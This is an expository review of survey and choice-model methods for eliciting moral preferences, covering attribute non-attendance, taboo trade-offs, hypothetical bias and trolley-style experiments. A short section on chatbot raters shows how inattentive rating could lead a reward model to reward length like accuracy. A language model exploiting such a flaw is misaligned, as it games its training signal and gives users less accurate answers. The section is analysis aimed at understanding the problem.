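Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025), in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, show that the difficulty of the questions also affects how much information people use. They asked 1,432 Australians to choose between two states of health 21 times. Five attributes described each state: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. In half of the survey designs, two of the five were the same in both options, leaving three differences to weigh. The estimated share of people who used all five attributes was 28 to 54 per cent in these designs, compared with 22 to 28 per cent in the others, depending on how the researchers had constructed the questions. If people had ignored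 attributes only because they didn't care about them, easier questions should have made no difference. However, the estimated share who ignored everything was also higher with the easier questions in three of the four comparisons, in one case 23 per cent rather than 9 per cent.

### Asking people and inferring it from their choices

The simplest way to detect non-attendance is to ask respondents which attributes they ignored. Colombo and colleagues asked 441 people whether they had always, sometimes or never considered each attribute. Treating "sometimes" as "never" significantly changed the estimates. But people's reports are not always reliable. Colombo and colleagues cite a Swedish study by Carlsson, Kataria and Lampi in which people who said they had ignored an attribute often gave it about as much weight as everyone else did.

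Other researchers infer non-attendance from the choices themselves, using a latent class model with some weights fixed at zero. With two attributes there are four classes: people who use both, only one, only the other, or neither. With $k$ attributes there are $2^k$. For members of class $c$, the measured value of option $i$ is

$$V_i^{(c)} = \sum_k z_{ck}\,\beta_k\,x_{ik},$$

where $z_{ck}$ is 1 if they use attribute $k$ and 0 if they ignore it. The weights $\beta_k$ are the same in every class, so the classes differ only in what their members ignore.

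This model gives each person either the common weight or zero. Someone who gives salary a tenth of the common weight is closer to zero, so the model will probably count them as ignoring salary. *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* (Arora, Quaife and colleagues, 2022) shows how large this error can be. The table gives the estimated percentage of 202 community health workers who ignored each attribute of a job. The second model also lets the weights vary continuously between people, as a mixed logit does.

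| Attribute | Common weight or zero (%) | Weights vary between people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 100 | 0 |
| Workload | 83 | 68 |
| Chance to improve health | 72 | 0 |
| Quality of the facility | 70 | 0 |
| Training | 48 | 0 |
| Management | 22 | 0 |

The second model fitted the choices better, so most of the apparent non-attendance was probably weak preference. But each worker answered only seven questions, which is little evidence for telling a small weight from none. Some workers may also have misread the salaries. On average, workers seemed to prefer a below-average salary to an average one, and Arora and colleagues suspect that people saw "20%" and assumed it meant 20 per cent more.

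People's reports of which information they used can contradict what a model infers from their choices. Of the people whom Jiang and colleagues' model classed as ignoring every attribute, 56 per cent said they had considered the whole description. The classification did reflect a real difference in behaviour, since these people typically spent 3.2 minutes on the choices, compared with 6.3 minutes for those classed as using every attribute. But the model can misclassify people with weak preferences, and people may not want to admit that they rushed.

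Eye tracking, which records where on the screen a person looks, can't fully establish which information respondents ignore either. It can show that somebody never looked at a patient's age, but not that somebody who looked at it used it, because a person can read the age and then decide that it shouldn't count. The three methods therefore measure different things, and we should expect some disagreement between them.

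Researchers could also vary which attributes people see. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, choices made with different sets of visible attributes reveal both what people prefer and how often they pay attention to each attribute. Online shops already collect such data when customers filter products by feature. One assumption is that people attend to each attribute more than half the time, which may not hold in some surveys.

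### How common it is and how much it changes estimates

*Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research* (Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead, 2026) summarises three earlier reviews. Across the 32 articles reviewed by Petrolia and Hwang, an average of 47 per cent of respondents used every attribute (the range was 6 to 100 per cent), 42 per cent ignored at least one attribute other than cost, and 30 per cent ignored the cost. In a review of 20 environmental studies by Gonçalves and colleagues, between 60 and 90 per cent of respondents ignored the cost. Arora and colleagues' results suggest that some of these figures are too high, because many studies infer non-attendance with models that cannot distinguish ignoring an attribute from caring little about it.

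Most researchers don't check whether respondents do this. Hindsley and colleagues found 70 suitable articles published between 2021 and 2025 in six leading journals of environmental economics. Forty-eight did not mention non-attendance, and only two made it a main part of their analysis.

Hindsley and colleagues also reanalysed two surveys with a model in which people either use all the attributes or ignore all of them. In the first, 906 Florida residents chose between plans for improving Sarasota Bay, and about a quarter appeared to ignore all the attributes. Allowing for them made the weight on tax 50 per cent larger and the weights on the environmental improvements 20 to 28 per cent larger. What people would pay for an improvement is its weight divided by the weight on tax, so the estimated values fell by 15 to 20 per cent. For example, the value of restoring another acre of wetland a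 year fell from $23.19 to $18.45 per household. Each of these changes was smaller than the standard error of the original estimate.

In the second survey, 485 anglers chose between fishing trips, and about 45 per cent appeared to ignore everything. This time the correction raised the value of being allowed to keep another grouper by 27 per cent and that of a captain with a known reputation by 38 per cent, but lowered the value of being allowed to keep another king mackerel by 26 per cent. So an analyst can't correct for non-attendance by applying a standard discount to every value.

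If inattentive people ignored every attribute, the effect would resemble a fall in scale and hardly change the ratios of the weights. The ratios become misleading when people ignore some attributes more than others. Cost is the clearest example. In *Effects of payment vehicle non-attendance in choice experiments on value estimates*, Koetse (2016) argues that researchers usually can't tell whether people overlooked an attribute or didn't care about it. Koetse treats cost as an exception because people rarely ignore changes in their taxes or bills in real life, and reanalysed three surveys with a model in which only the weight on cost could be zero.

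| Survey | Change in payment | Ignored the payment (%) | Fall in estimated values (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch natural areas | Tax increase | 31 | 47–58 |
| Dutch natural areas | Tax cut | 88 | 96–97 |
| Water level in a Dutch lake | Tax increase | 45 | 56–64 |
| Water level in a Dutch lake | Tax cut | 70 | 81–83 |
| Water supply in Adelaide | Higher bill | 8 | 22 |
| Water supply in Adelaide | Rebate | 73 | 70 |

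People ignored tax cuts and rebates much more than increases, perhaps because they didn't believe they would ever receive the money. Koetse describes the corrected values as lower bounds because, in models with more classes, some people who had seemed to ignore the payment gave it a small weight.

Most moral surveys do not ask respondents to pay anything, but the same arithmetic applies to whatever unit the researcher uses to express values. If the unit is lives saved and some respondents ignore the number of lives, youth, health and the other attributes will appear to be worth more lives than they are.

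Correcting for non-attendance may still do little to improve predictions. *Investigating the Effect of Attribute Non-Attendance in Different Elicitation Formats* (2025) compared a hypothetical survey with three non-hypothetical versions. Accounting for the attributes people said they had ignored made the models fit significantly better and changed the estimated values, but did not substantially improve predictions. The next example suggests why.

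### When attention changes

Suppose a survey asks people which of two groups to save, and describes each group by its size and the ages of its members. Everyone gives each life saved a weight of 1. Sixty per cent of people add 0.5 for each young person saved, and the other 40 per cent ignore age. As an approximation, a pooled model reports the average weight on youth:

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3.$$

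The estimate will differ slightly from 0.3 because the logit formula is curved. When the choice is between one young person and one old person, 62 per cent of those who use age save the young person, as do half of those who ignore it. That makes 57 per cent overall, which corresponds to a weight of 0.296. As long as the mix of people and questions stays the same, a weight of 0.3 predicts choices fairly well, although no one in the survey has that weight.

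Now suppose the 40 per cent overlooked age because it was in small print, and would also add 0.5 if they noticed it. Photographs of the victims would show everyone their ages. A written report that gave only the number of victims would leave their ages out. The table shows the percentage of people who would save the younger group.

| Choice | Forecast from the pooled weight | Original survey | Everyone uses age | Nobody uses age |
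|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five young people or seven old people | 38 | 42 | 62 | 12 |
| Five young people or six old people | 62 | 60 | 82 | 27 |

A machine using the pooled weight would save the seven old people in the first choice, although most people who had seen the photographs would save the five young ones. In the second, it would save the five young people, although most people who knew only the numbers would save the six.

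If the 40 per cent had instead ignored age because they think it is irrelevant, the photographs would change nothing and the forecast would still be about right. The original survey answers would be the same in both cases, so to choose between the two predictions, the designers would need to know why people ignored age, or run the survey again with age displayed more clearly.

Changes in presentation seem to affect which information people use, although the evidence is uneven. *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics*, a study of livestock markets, estimated non-attendance before and after giving respondents a reminder. In one model the share who used every attribute rose from 6 to 18 per cent, but in another it stayed below 1 per cent. *Mode and Frame Matter* compared ways of running a survey and found that members of internet panels were more likely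 to say they had considered everything than people who answered by post or in an interview. This is surprising if non-attendance comes from a lack of engagement, because one would expect interviewers to reduce it.

The order of the attributes may also matter. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the people who used all five attributes, mobility became less important and anxiety more important. Mobility came first in every description and anxiety last, so people who used only some of the attributes may have favoured those near the top. Jiang and colleagues did not vary the order, so this is only a possible explanation.

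### Refusing to trade

Some people notice an attribute and understand it, but refuse to trade it for something else. Psychologists describe a trade as taboo if it sacrifices something people hold sacred, such as human life, for something ordinary, such as money. *Discrete choice analysis & taboos* (Chorus, 2019) presents a choice model of such refusals that Chorus developed with Pudāne, Mouter and Campbell.

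They asked 99 Dutch car commuters to support or oppose 16 transport policies. Each policy raised or lowered four things: car tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year. Nine of the policies made the roads more dangerous in some way while cutting tax or travel time. The model adds a penalty for these policies to the usual weighted sum:

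$$V = \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \tau\,T,$$

where $T$ is 1 if the policy contains at least one taboo trade-off and 0 if it contains none. The penalty $\tau$ does not depend on how many lives are at stake or how much money the policy saves.

The average penalty was −1.02, compared with a weight of −1.52 on deaths, but it varied widely between people. In the ordinary model, which has no penalty, the weights on deaths and injuries were 19 per cent larger, because a refusal could be explained only as strong concern for safety. This error would carry over to decisions that break no taboo, such as raising tax to make roads safer. The ratio of the average weights implies that preventing five deaths a year is worth about €260 a year to each car owner in the ordinary model, and about €200 when the penalty is included.

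The evidence for the penalty is fairly weak. Adding the penalty to the model reduced the average error in predicted support for the nine taboo policies from 3.7 to 2.7 percentage points, but Chorus and colleagues tested the predictions on the same answers they used to estimate it. They also fitted a version with two classes, in which 77 per cent of people have no penalty and 23 per cent have one so large that they would reject every taboo policy. Only 16 of the 99 respondents opposed all nine of these policies, and some of them may have had other reasons for doing so, so 23 per cent looks too high.

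It is also unclear whether the penalty would apply when a car is about to crash. The commuters could reject a policy and keep things as they were, but there is no such option in a crash. Chorus asks whether a trade-off is still taboo when someone is forced to make it.

### Thresholds and strict priorities

Few researchers build rules of this kind into models of moral choice. Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, reviewed 277 articles on moral decisions, choice models and machine learning. All the stated-choice health studies they found used a sum of weighted attributes, and only one, about relaxing COVID-19 lockdowns, added a different rule, the taboo penalty. Smeele and colleagues warn that the usual models could mislead policymakers, because people often make moral decisions by rules of thumb or emotion.

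*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews with 20 members of the American public about allocating kidneys. Participants first discussed which features of patients should matter. They then chose between two patients in each of three cases and explained their reasoning. The descriptions covered the years of life a transplant would add, number of dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and serious crimes.

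Participants often ignored information, for three kinds of reasons. Most thought working hours were irrelevant. Some dismissed features on which the patients differed only slightly. One participant, for example, decided based on a five-year difference in life expectancy because the patients' waiting times differed by only two years. Some also ignored differences once both patients had passed a threshold. Three participants cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not whether there were one or two.

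A model with a constant weight per dependent misrepresents such a threshold. Suppose a respondent gives a patient one point for having any dependents, and the survey describes patients with zero, one or two dependents. The best-fitting straight line gives half a point per dependent. This line fits the survey tolerably well, but it predicts a two-point difference between a patient with one dependent and a patient with five, when the respondent sees no difference.

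Some thresholds may have come from the interview itself. The researchers told participants that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and four participants then treated waiting time as important only when it fell in that range. With different background information, they might have used different thresholds.

When the choice was hard, eight participants decided by a single feature, and four gave each patient points. Several had a strict order of priorities. One looked first at years of life, and considered dependents only if the years were close. A weighted sum can match the answers from a rule like this within a survey and still make wrong predictions outside it. Suppose someone always chooses the patient who would gain more years, and uses dependents only to break ties. If the two patients in each survey question differ by either zero or at least five years, and by at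 most two dependents, a weight of 1 per year and 2 per dependent reproduces every answer. But if one patient would gain five more years and the other has three more dependents, the model gives the second patient the higher score, six points to five, while the person would choose the first.

Features also interacted. Two participants said dependents mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was young and so probably had young children. A model that adds up separate weights can't represent this unless the analyst includes a term for the combination.

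Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models leave out much of how people decide. Their interviews are persuasive evidence that people use such rules, but 20 interviews are too few to show how common each rule is, and two of the three cases came from an earlier study in which people had found them difficult. Participants also described their own methods imprecisely. When the researchers showed them five strategies, many said that adding up weights was closest to what they did but could not say what the weights were. Some confused their own method with the one they would recommend as a policy.

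### Learning people's rules from their choices

A model can learn some of these rules without asking people to describe them. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, replace the constant weight on each attribute with a curve. In the simplest version,

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_k \big[h_k(x_{Ak}) - h_k(x_{Bk})\big]\right),$$

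where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $h_k$ converts the level of attribute $k$ into points. If every curve is a straight line, this is the ordinary logit model. A flat curve means that the person ignores the attribute, and a curve that jumps once and then stays level is a threshold. A further version lets the curve for one attribute depend on the level of another, so that extra years of life can matter more for patients without dependents.

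Cousins and colleagues estimated a separate model for each respondent in two earlier surveys about kidney patients. They used 70 per cent of each person's answers to estimate the model and the rest to test it. They also created five artificial decision-makers that followed rules taken from the interviews. The table shows the average percentage of choices that each kind of model predicted correctly.

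| Model | 15 people | 40 people | Artificial decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| Decision tree | 83 | 79 | 82 |
| Neural network | 89 | 86 | 87 |
| Random forest | 86 | 85 | 87 |
| Learned curves | 90 | 90 | 89 |

For real people, the learned curves predicted either no better than logistic regression or one percentage point better. The neural networks and random forests did slightly worse, although Smeele and colleagues had found that machine learning usually predicts choices more accurately than the standard models. Those comparisons mostly used larger datasets on other subjects, whereas here each model had to learn from one person's answers.

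However, the curves are easier to interpret. For one participant, having one dependent instead of none made a large difference, but a second dependent added little. Years of life mattered only for patients with no dependents. The curves predicted 78 per cent of this person's choices and logistic regression predicted 76 per cent, but the regression showed neither the threshold nor the interaction.

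Like the 2025 study of elicitation formats, this test shows that modeling attention more realistically need not improve predictions much when the new questions resemble the old ones. The two models would disagree more about a patient with five dependents, but Cousins and colleagues tested them only on held-back answers from the same surveys. They also assume IIA for choices among more than two patients, so even a model that captures thresholds accurately would get near-duplicates wrong.

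The curves also cannot show why someone ignored an attribute. A person who thinks criminal records are irrelevant and a person who never read that line would both have a flat curve.

### People who rate chatbot answers

Non-attendance could also affect the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. A person comparing two answers can see at once which is longer or better laid out, but checking which is more accurate may take several minutes.

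Suppose every rater would give an accurate answer two points more than an inaccurate one, and a long answer half a point more than a short one. If only a quarter of raters check the facts, the pooled weight on accuracy is about $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$, the same as the weight on length. Given a choice between a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one, 82 per cent of raters who check would choose the accurate answer, but only 38 per cent of those who don't, which makes 49 per cent overall. The reward model would therefore score the two answers about equally, although every rater would prefer the accurate one if they knew which it was. A language model trained on these scores could then earn as much reward for long answers as for accurate ones.

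The comparison with surveys is limited because raters have to judge the accuracy of a chatbot's answer for themselves. In a stated-choice survey, the patient's age is on the screen, so a respondent who ignores it has overlooked or rejected information they had. A rater may care about accuracy but misjudge it, and a model with some weights fixed at zero would count that rater as ignoring accuracy. Asking raters to pay more attention might help those who didn't check accuracy, but not those who lack the knowledge to check it.

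The attributes of chatbot answers can also be correlated. If longer answers also tend to be more accurate, it may be unclear from the comparisons which quality people were rewarding. Developers could separate the two by writing pairs of answers that differ in accuracy but match in length and style. This may also help people consider all the information, since Jiang and colleagues found that they were more likely to do so when some of the attributes were the same in both options.

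## Do people choose in reality as they choose in surveys?

Even respondents who read every attribute carefully may choose differently when the choice has real consequences. This difference is called hypothetical bias. Economists have measured it since the 1970s, mostly by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they actually pay. People usually overstate what they would pay, typically by a third to two-fifths. Much less evidence exists about moral choices, where the difference can go in either direction.

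### What researchers compare surveys with

*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviews 57 studies that compared stated-choice experiments with something more realistic. In a common test, one group of people chooses between steaks at different prices, knowing that the choices are hypothetical. Another group makes the same choices, knowing that the researchers will draw one question at random and carry out each person's answer to it, taking the money and handing over the steak. Any question might be drawn, so this group has a reason to take all of them seriously.

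In the second part of the review, Haghani and colleagues define hypothetical bias as a deviation from choices made in "a more realistic (but not necessarily naturalistic) setting". They sort these settings by realism. The table illustrates each kind of setting with a driver's choice of route and gives the number of studies that used that kind.

| What researchers compared the survey with | Example | Studies |
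|---|---|---|
| Laboratory choices with real consequences | Paying real tolls in a driving simulator | 39 |
| Choices in the field under instruction | Making set trips at set times in one's own car | 7 |
| Choices that people report or know someone is recording | Routes drawn on a map or tracked by a GPS device | 16 |
| Choices that researchers observe without influencing them | Routes taken from mobile phone data | 7 |

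Most tests compare survey answers with choices made in a laboratory, where people usually spend money the researchers have just given them and know somebody is watching. Such a test can show that real consequences change people's choices, but the new choices may still differ from those people make when nobody is studying them.

Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter, whose work Haghani and colleagues describe, found a smaller gap between survey and real choices when the same people made both. People seem to remember what they said and try to be consistent with it.

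### How large the gap is

Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies that had asked for hypothetical and real payments in the same way. They divided the average hypothetical payment in each comparison by the average real one, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. The median ratio was 1.35, the mean was 2.60 and the highest was 25. A few extreme results thus account for much of the common belief that people overstate their values by a factor of two or three.

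Murphy and colleagues also found that the ratio of stated to actual payments was higher for larger stated sums. They report almost no bias when people say they would pay $10 and a ratio of 2 when people say $32.50, but their simplest model gives a ratio of 1.84 at about $7, so the exact figures are unreliable. Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because exaggerating an answer makes it larger.

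*Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019), a later analysis with far more data, reached a similar result. Across 462 comparisons from 87 studies, the median ratio was 1.41 and the mean was 2.11.

Researchers have had less success in explaining why the ratio varies. Of the six earlier meta-analyses that Atozou and colleagues compared, three associated goods that people buy for themselves with less bias than public goods such as clean air, one found no significant difference, and one found more bias. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) reports that adding the two factors in its title substantially improved earlier models. It also points out that the standard theory of stated preferences gives no useful guidance because it does not allow for the bias.

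So an analyst can't simply divide every stated value by 1.35. Most moral surveys don't produce a price to divide. The important question for them is whether people would weigh attributes such as age and number of lives the same way if the choice were real, and tests of choice experiments come closer to answering it.

### Overall demand and trade-offs

The results of these tests differ a good deal between fields, as Haghani and colleagues found.

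| Field | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 15 | Mixed |
| Consumer goods | 18 | 11 found strong evidence of bias |
| Health | 10 | 7 found no bias or a negligible one |
| Transport | 14 | Only 2 found no significant bias |

The health studies may overstate how closely survey answers match real choices. All of them compared the survey answers and real choices of the same people, which seems to reduce the gap between the two.

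In transport, the bias often runs the other way, with surveys understating how much people value their time. Brownstone and colleagues compared a survey with the tolls that American drivers paid to avoid a congested road, and the tolls implied a much higher value of time. In a laboratory experiment by Krčál and colleagues, the value of avoiding an unexpected wait was 70 per cent as high in the survey as in real choices. Haghani and colleagues connect this with an experiment by Kang and Camerer, in which people paid more to avoid eating something unpleasant when they would really have to eat it. People who are calm may underestimate how much they will dislike a traffic jam or a nasty taste. Many moral dilemmas are also about avoiding something bad, so it is unsafe to assume that respondents exaggerate.

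Across several fields, surveys predict trade-offs between attributes better than they predict whether people will accept an offer at all. Lusk and Schroeder found that people making hypothetical choices overstated their willingness to buy steak, but were about right on how much more they would pay for a better one. In a study of donations for restoring land after wildfires, Ready and colleagues found that three times as many people agreed to donate when the donation was hypothetical as when it was real.

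Suppose that 60 of 100 survey respondents agree to donate, 45 to a forest and 15 to a wetland. If only 20 would really pay, 15 might still choose the forest and 5 the wetland. The survey would then greatly overstate how many people donate but be right about which project they prefer. In a choice model, the error would be in the constant for donating, while the weights on each project's features would keep their ratios.

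This is fairly reassuring for surveys like the kidney study, which asked only who should come first, but less so for surveys that ask whether people would give something up to help someone. Moral content may also bias the trade-offs. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter found that hypothetical choices overstated what people would pay for features of a wildlife campaign, but not for features of a voucher for their own use. They suggest that people enjoy seeing themselves as generous, and that a survey lets them do so without paying.

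### Predicting who will accept a treatment

Medical researchers can check predictions against what each person actually did. Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, combined ten studies that used survey answers to predict whether each respondent would accept something such as a vaccine or a screening test. The models correctly predicted the choices of 89 per cent of the people who accepted, but only 52 per cent of those who refused.

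A hospital cannot work out from these figures alone how often a prediction will come true, because that also depends on how many people accept. The table applies the two percentages to a hundred people.

| People who really accept | People predicted to accept | Predictions of acceptance that come true (%) | Predictions of refusal that come true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 81 | 88 | 54 |
| 50 | 69 | 65 | 83 |
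| 20 | 56 | 32 | 95 |

The forecast total is about right when acceptance is common, but when acceptance is rare, the models predict far too much of it, and two out of three people they expect to accept will refuse. The calculation assumes the percentages stay the same as acceptance changes, which is doubtful because Zhang and colleagues found very large differences between studies. Predictions of refusal were better for surveys carried out in clinics and for models that treated the option of refusing more flexibly.

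None of the 14 studies in the review tested whether trade-offs between attributes matched those in real choices. So although the health evidence looks the most encouraging, it provides little information about the weights a designer would want to transfer.

### Swiss votes on citizenship

One political study did test the effects of separate attributes, using a decision about other people's lives. Some Swiss municipalities used to hold referendums on individual applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, education, country of origin and other attributes. Hainmueller and Yamamoto, who helped to introduce the AMCE, worked with Hangartner to compare these votes with surveys in *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior* (2015).

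They showed a representative sample of the same population imaginary applicants with the same attributes. Respondents saw either a short text about each applicant or a table of attributes, and judged applicants either one at a time or two side by side. The survey that showed two applicants in a table came closest to the referendums. On average, its estimate of an attribute's effect was within two percentage points of the effect in the real votes.

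This is among the best evidence that stated choices about other people can match real ones. However, the voters were also choosing from written descriptions, and the decision had little effect on them personally, so the survey resembled the real decision in almost every way except its consequences. A driver in an accident has no written description to read, and a person asked to give up money or safety has more to lose than a Swiss voter did.

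### When a truthful answer is the best strategy

Economists have a theory of when survey answers should be truthful. *Truth in Consequentiality* (Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, 2012) builds on Carson and Groves's argument that truthfulness depends on whether respondents think the survey is consequential, not on whether it is called hypothetical. Respondents think a survey is consequential if they care about the possible outcomes and believe their answers might influence which one happens.

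Imagine a survey that asks whether the government should plant trees and charge every household for them. A truthful answer is the best strategy under four conditions:

- The respondent cares about the outcome.
- The government can make people pay.
- The question is a yes-or-no vote on a single project, and this is exactly the project that the government might carry out.
- A yes vote never makes the project less likely, and sometimes makes it more likely.

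To see why, let $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ be the probabilities that the government plants the trees after this person votes yes or no. Let $U_1$ be the value to the person of having the trees and paying for them, and $U_0$ the value of leaving things as they are. The expected gain from voting yes instead of no is

$$(p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}})\,(U_1 - U_0).$$

By the fourth condition, the first bracket is never negative, so the gain has the same sign as $U_1 - U_0$. A person therefore can't do better than to vote yes if they want the project and no if they don't. The size of the bracket doesn't matter, so in theory a one-in-a-million chance of changing the outcome is enough. But if the chance is exactly zero, every answer is equally good and the theory predicts nothing.

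It is harder to get truthful answers to a series of questions than to a single one. Suppose the survey also asks about a smaller planting scheme, and the government will adopt at most one of the two. A respondent values the large scheme at 1 and the small one at 3. If voting yes to the large scheme raises its chance of adoption by one percentage point and lowers the small scheme's by the same amount, the expected gain from voting yes is $0.01 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 3 = -0.02$. The respondent should vote against the large scheme even though they would rather have it than nothing.

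Vossler and colleagues show that people can still answer a series of yes-or-no questions truthfully if the questions are independent, meaning that each vote affects at most one policy and each policy depends on the votes for at most one project. Most surveys about how machines should make moral decisions fail this condition by design. Noothigattu and colleagues' procedure combines every answer into a single set of weights, which then decides every future dilemma. A respondent who cares about the overall result therefore has to consider how an answer will change the weights, as well as which outcome they prefer in the case on the screen.

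Respondents sometimes misreport their preferences strategically. Some experiments pay participants a known amount for each outcome, so the researchers know which answers are truthful. Haghani and colleagues cite one such experiment by Meginnis and colleagues, which found that some participants misrepresented their preferences to influence the result. Drivers might similarly reject every toll road in a survey to discourage the government from building one.

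### The test in Quebec

Vossler and colleagues tested the theory by asking people in Quebec about projects to plant rows of trees on farmland. They divided participants into four groups, three of which faced real payments. The first group had a rule for turning votes into a decision that made it clear that the questions were independent. The second had an equivalent rule that made this less obvious, and the third didn't know the rule. The researchers told the fourth group, which paid nothing, that policymakers would see the results, but didn't say how policymakers would use them.

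The three groups with real payments placed statistically indistinguishable values on the projects, so people seem to have answered truthfully even when they did not know the rule. The fourth group's values differed, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers kept only participants who thought their answers had more than a "weak" chance of influencing policy.

This supports the idea that belief in consequences matters, but it does not quite fit the theory, which predicts that even a weak chance of consequences would be enough. It does not prove the idea, because the researchers did not assign beliefs, and people who trust the government to listen may also be more careful respondents. A real difference is harder to detect when a comparison includes fewer people.

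Beliefs about a survey's consequences can also push answers in opposite directions. In a renewable energy study by Zawojska and colleagues, described by Haghani and colleagues, people who believed the survey would affect policy were willing to pay more, while those who believed they would really have to pay were willing to pay less. A moral survey about strangers often has only the first effect, because respondents will not have to pay.

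### Warnings, oaths and certainty questions

When researchers can't make a choice real, they may try to get people to answer as if it were. The most common method, called cheap talk, is to explain before the survey that people tend to overstate what they would pay, suggest why, and ask respondents to choose as they would in real life.

Methods of reducing hypothetical bias seem to help on average. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.08 in comparisons that used one and 1.58 in those that did not. But the two sets of comparisons came from different studies of different goods, so the methods may not account for all of the difference.

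Haghani and colleagues reviewed 56 tests of such methods in choice experiments. Cheap talk often lowered stated values, but comparisons with real choices showed that it sometimes removed only part of the bias. In one study, it worked only for people who found the questions easy. Solemn oaths, in which respondents swear to answer honestly, left values unchanged in three of four studies.

Another method is to ask people how certain they are of each answer. Champ and colleagues found that hypothetical donations were much higher than real ones overall, but not among people who were very certain they would donate. Analysts can then count uncertain acceptances as refusals or give them less weight. They disagree about how to adjust, and Beck and colleagues found that the wrong adjustment can make the bias worse.

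Giving people time to think has also had mixed results. Respondents given a night to think over their answers about vaccines said they would pay less, which the researchers saw as an improvement. But in a study of cash payments for better hygiene in Africa, people given extra time named lower payments than people who answered at once, and the real figure was higher than both groups' answers.

About half of the tests in the review had no real choices to compare the survey answers with. Researchers assumed that stated values were too high, and counted a method as successful if it lowered them. If an oath changes nothing, they can't tell whether it failed or whether there was no bias to remove. This is a serious problem for moral surveys, because a warning has to tell respondents which way people usually err, and nobody knows which way that is for moral choices.

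### Moral choices with real stakes

Some experimenters have given moral choices real consequences on a small scale. FeldmanHall and colleagues let participants keep money and have someone else receive a painful electric shock, or give up money to prevent the shock. Haghani and colleagues report that the same participants kept more money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical, which suggests that surveys overstate how kind people are.

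Teper and colleagues found the opposite. They asked some people whether they would cheat on a mathematics test and gave others the chance to do it. The second group cheated less than the first group said they would. The two studies differ in many ways, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Perhaps people underestimate both how tempting real money is and how uneasy they will feel when about to cheat, and which matters more may depend on the situation.

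FeldmanHall's team later found that the gap shrank when they described the hypothetical situation in more detail, including how much money was at stake. This suggests that part of the gap comes from missing detail in surveys. Respondents who read only two lines about a stranger and a sum of money have little to picture, so they may fall back on a general rule against causing harm.

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) reports an experiment with a real version of the trolley problem. Participants saw two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. A machine was set to give the five mice a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. (No mouse actually received a shock.) Of those who faced the cages, 84 per cent pressed the button. Of a separate group who only read about the situation,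 66 per cent said they would.

Participants' answers to a set of standard hypothetical dilemmas did not predict who would press the button. This matters less for an AI system that follows the majority than for one that tries to learn each user's own values, since most people pressed the button in both versions. The difference between the versions also matters for any method that uses the exact split, because the odds of pressing were about two to one (66 to 34) in one version and about five to one (84 to 16) in the other.

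Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, notes that other researchers have criticised the mouse study. He also reports that in a later experiment by Bostyn and colleagues, involving painful but safe shocks to people, answers to hypothetical dilemmas did have some predictive power.

Dickinson's own experiment recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley problems four to five years earlier and gave them a version with real money. Each bag on the tracks stood for another participant's $1 bonus, and the trolley would destroy any bag it hit. Each person decided whether to pull the lever in 15 situations, with up to five bags on either track. Dickinson then drew situations at random and carried out the decisions, so some participants lost their bonus because of a stranger's choice. The person deciding always kept their own bonus.

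People who had minimised deaths in the hypothetical dilemmas were significantly more likely to minimise lost bonuses. People who had let more people die when saving them would have done no more harm were also more likely to do the same with bonuses, but this result rests on very few people, because only about 5 per cent of participants ever made such a choice with bonuses. Evidence for the other kinds of choice was weaker.

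The answers still had some predictive power after four years, which is impressive. But the experiment shows only that people who answer differently in surveys also tend to act differently in reality. It doesn't show that the same share of people would pull the lever in both. Losing a dollar is also a poor substitute for losing a life. When there were bonuses on both tracks, about 87 per cent of participants always destroyed the smaller number. With so little at stake, few seem to have felt the reluctance to sacrifice one for many that makes the original problem difficult.

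Dickinson also found that personality traits such as narcissism and a lack of empathy predicted harmful choices in the hypothetical dilemmas, but not when real bonuses were at stake. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were less likely to minimise deaths in the hypothetical dilemmas but more likely to minimise lost bonuses. A model that used such traits to adjust survey answers for a new population could therefore adjust them in the wrong direction.

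### Cars that people approve of but would not buy

The best-known conflict between moral approval and personal choice concerns self-driving cars. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys. In one, 76 per cent of participants said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People also wanted others to buy such cars, but they preferred a car that would protect its passengers for themselves.

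This is a social dilemma because each person is safest if everyone else's car would sacrifice its passengers and their own would not. A law could require all cars to follow the same rule, but participants disliked that idea. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median stated likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one.

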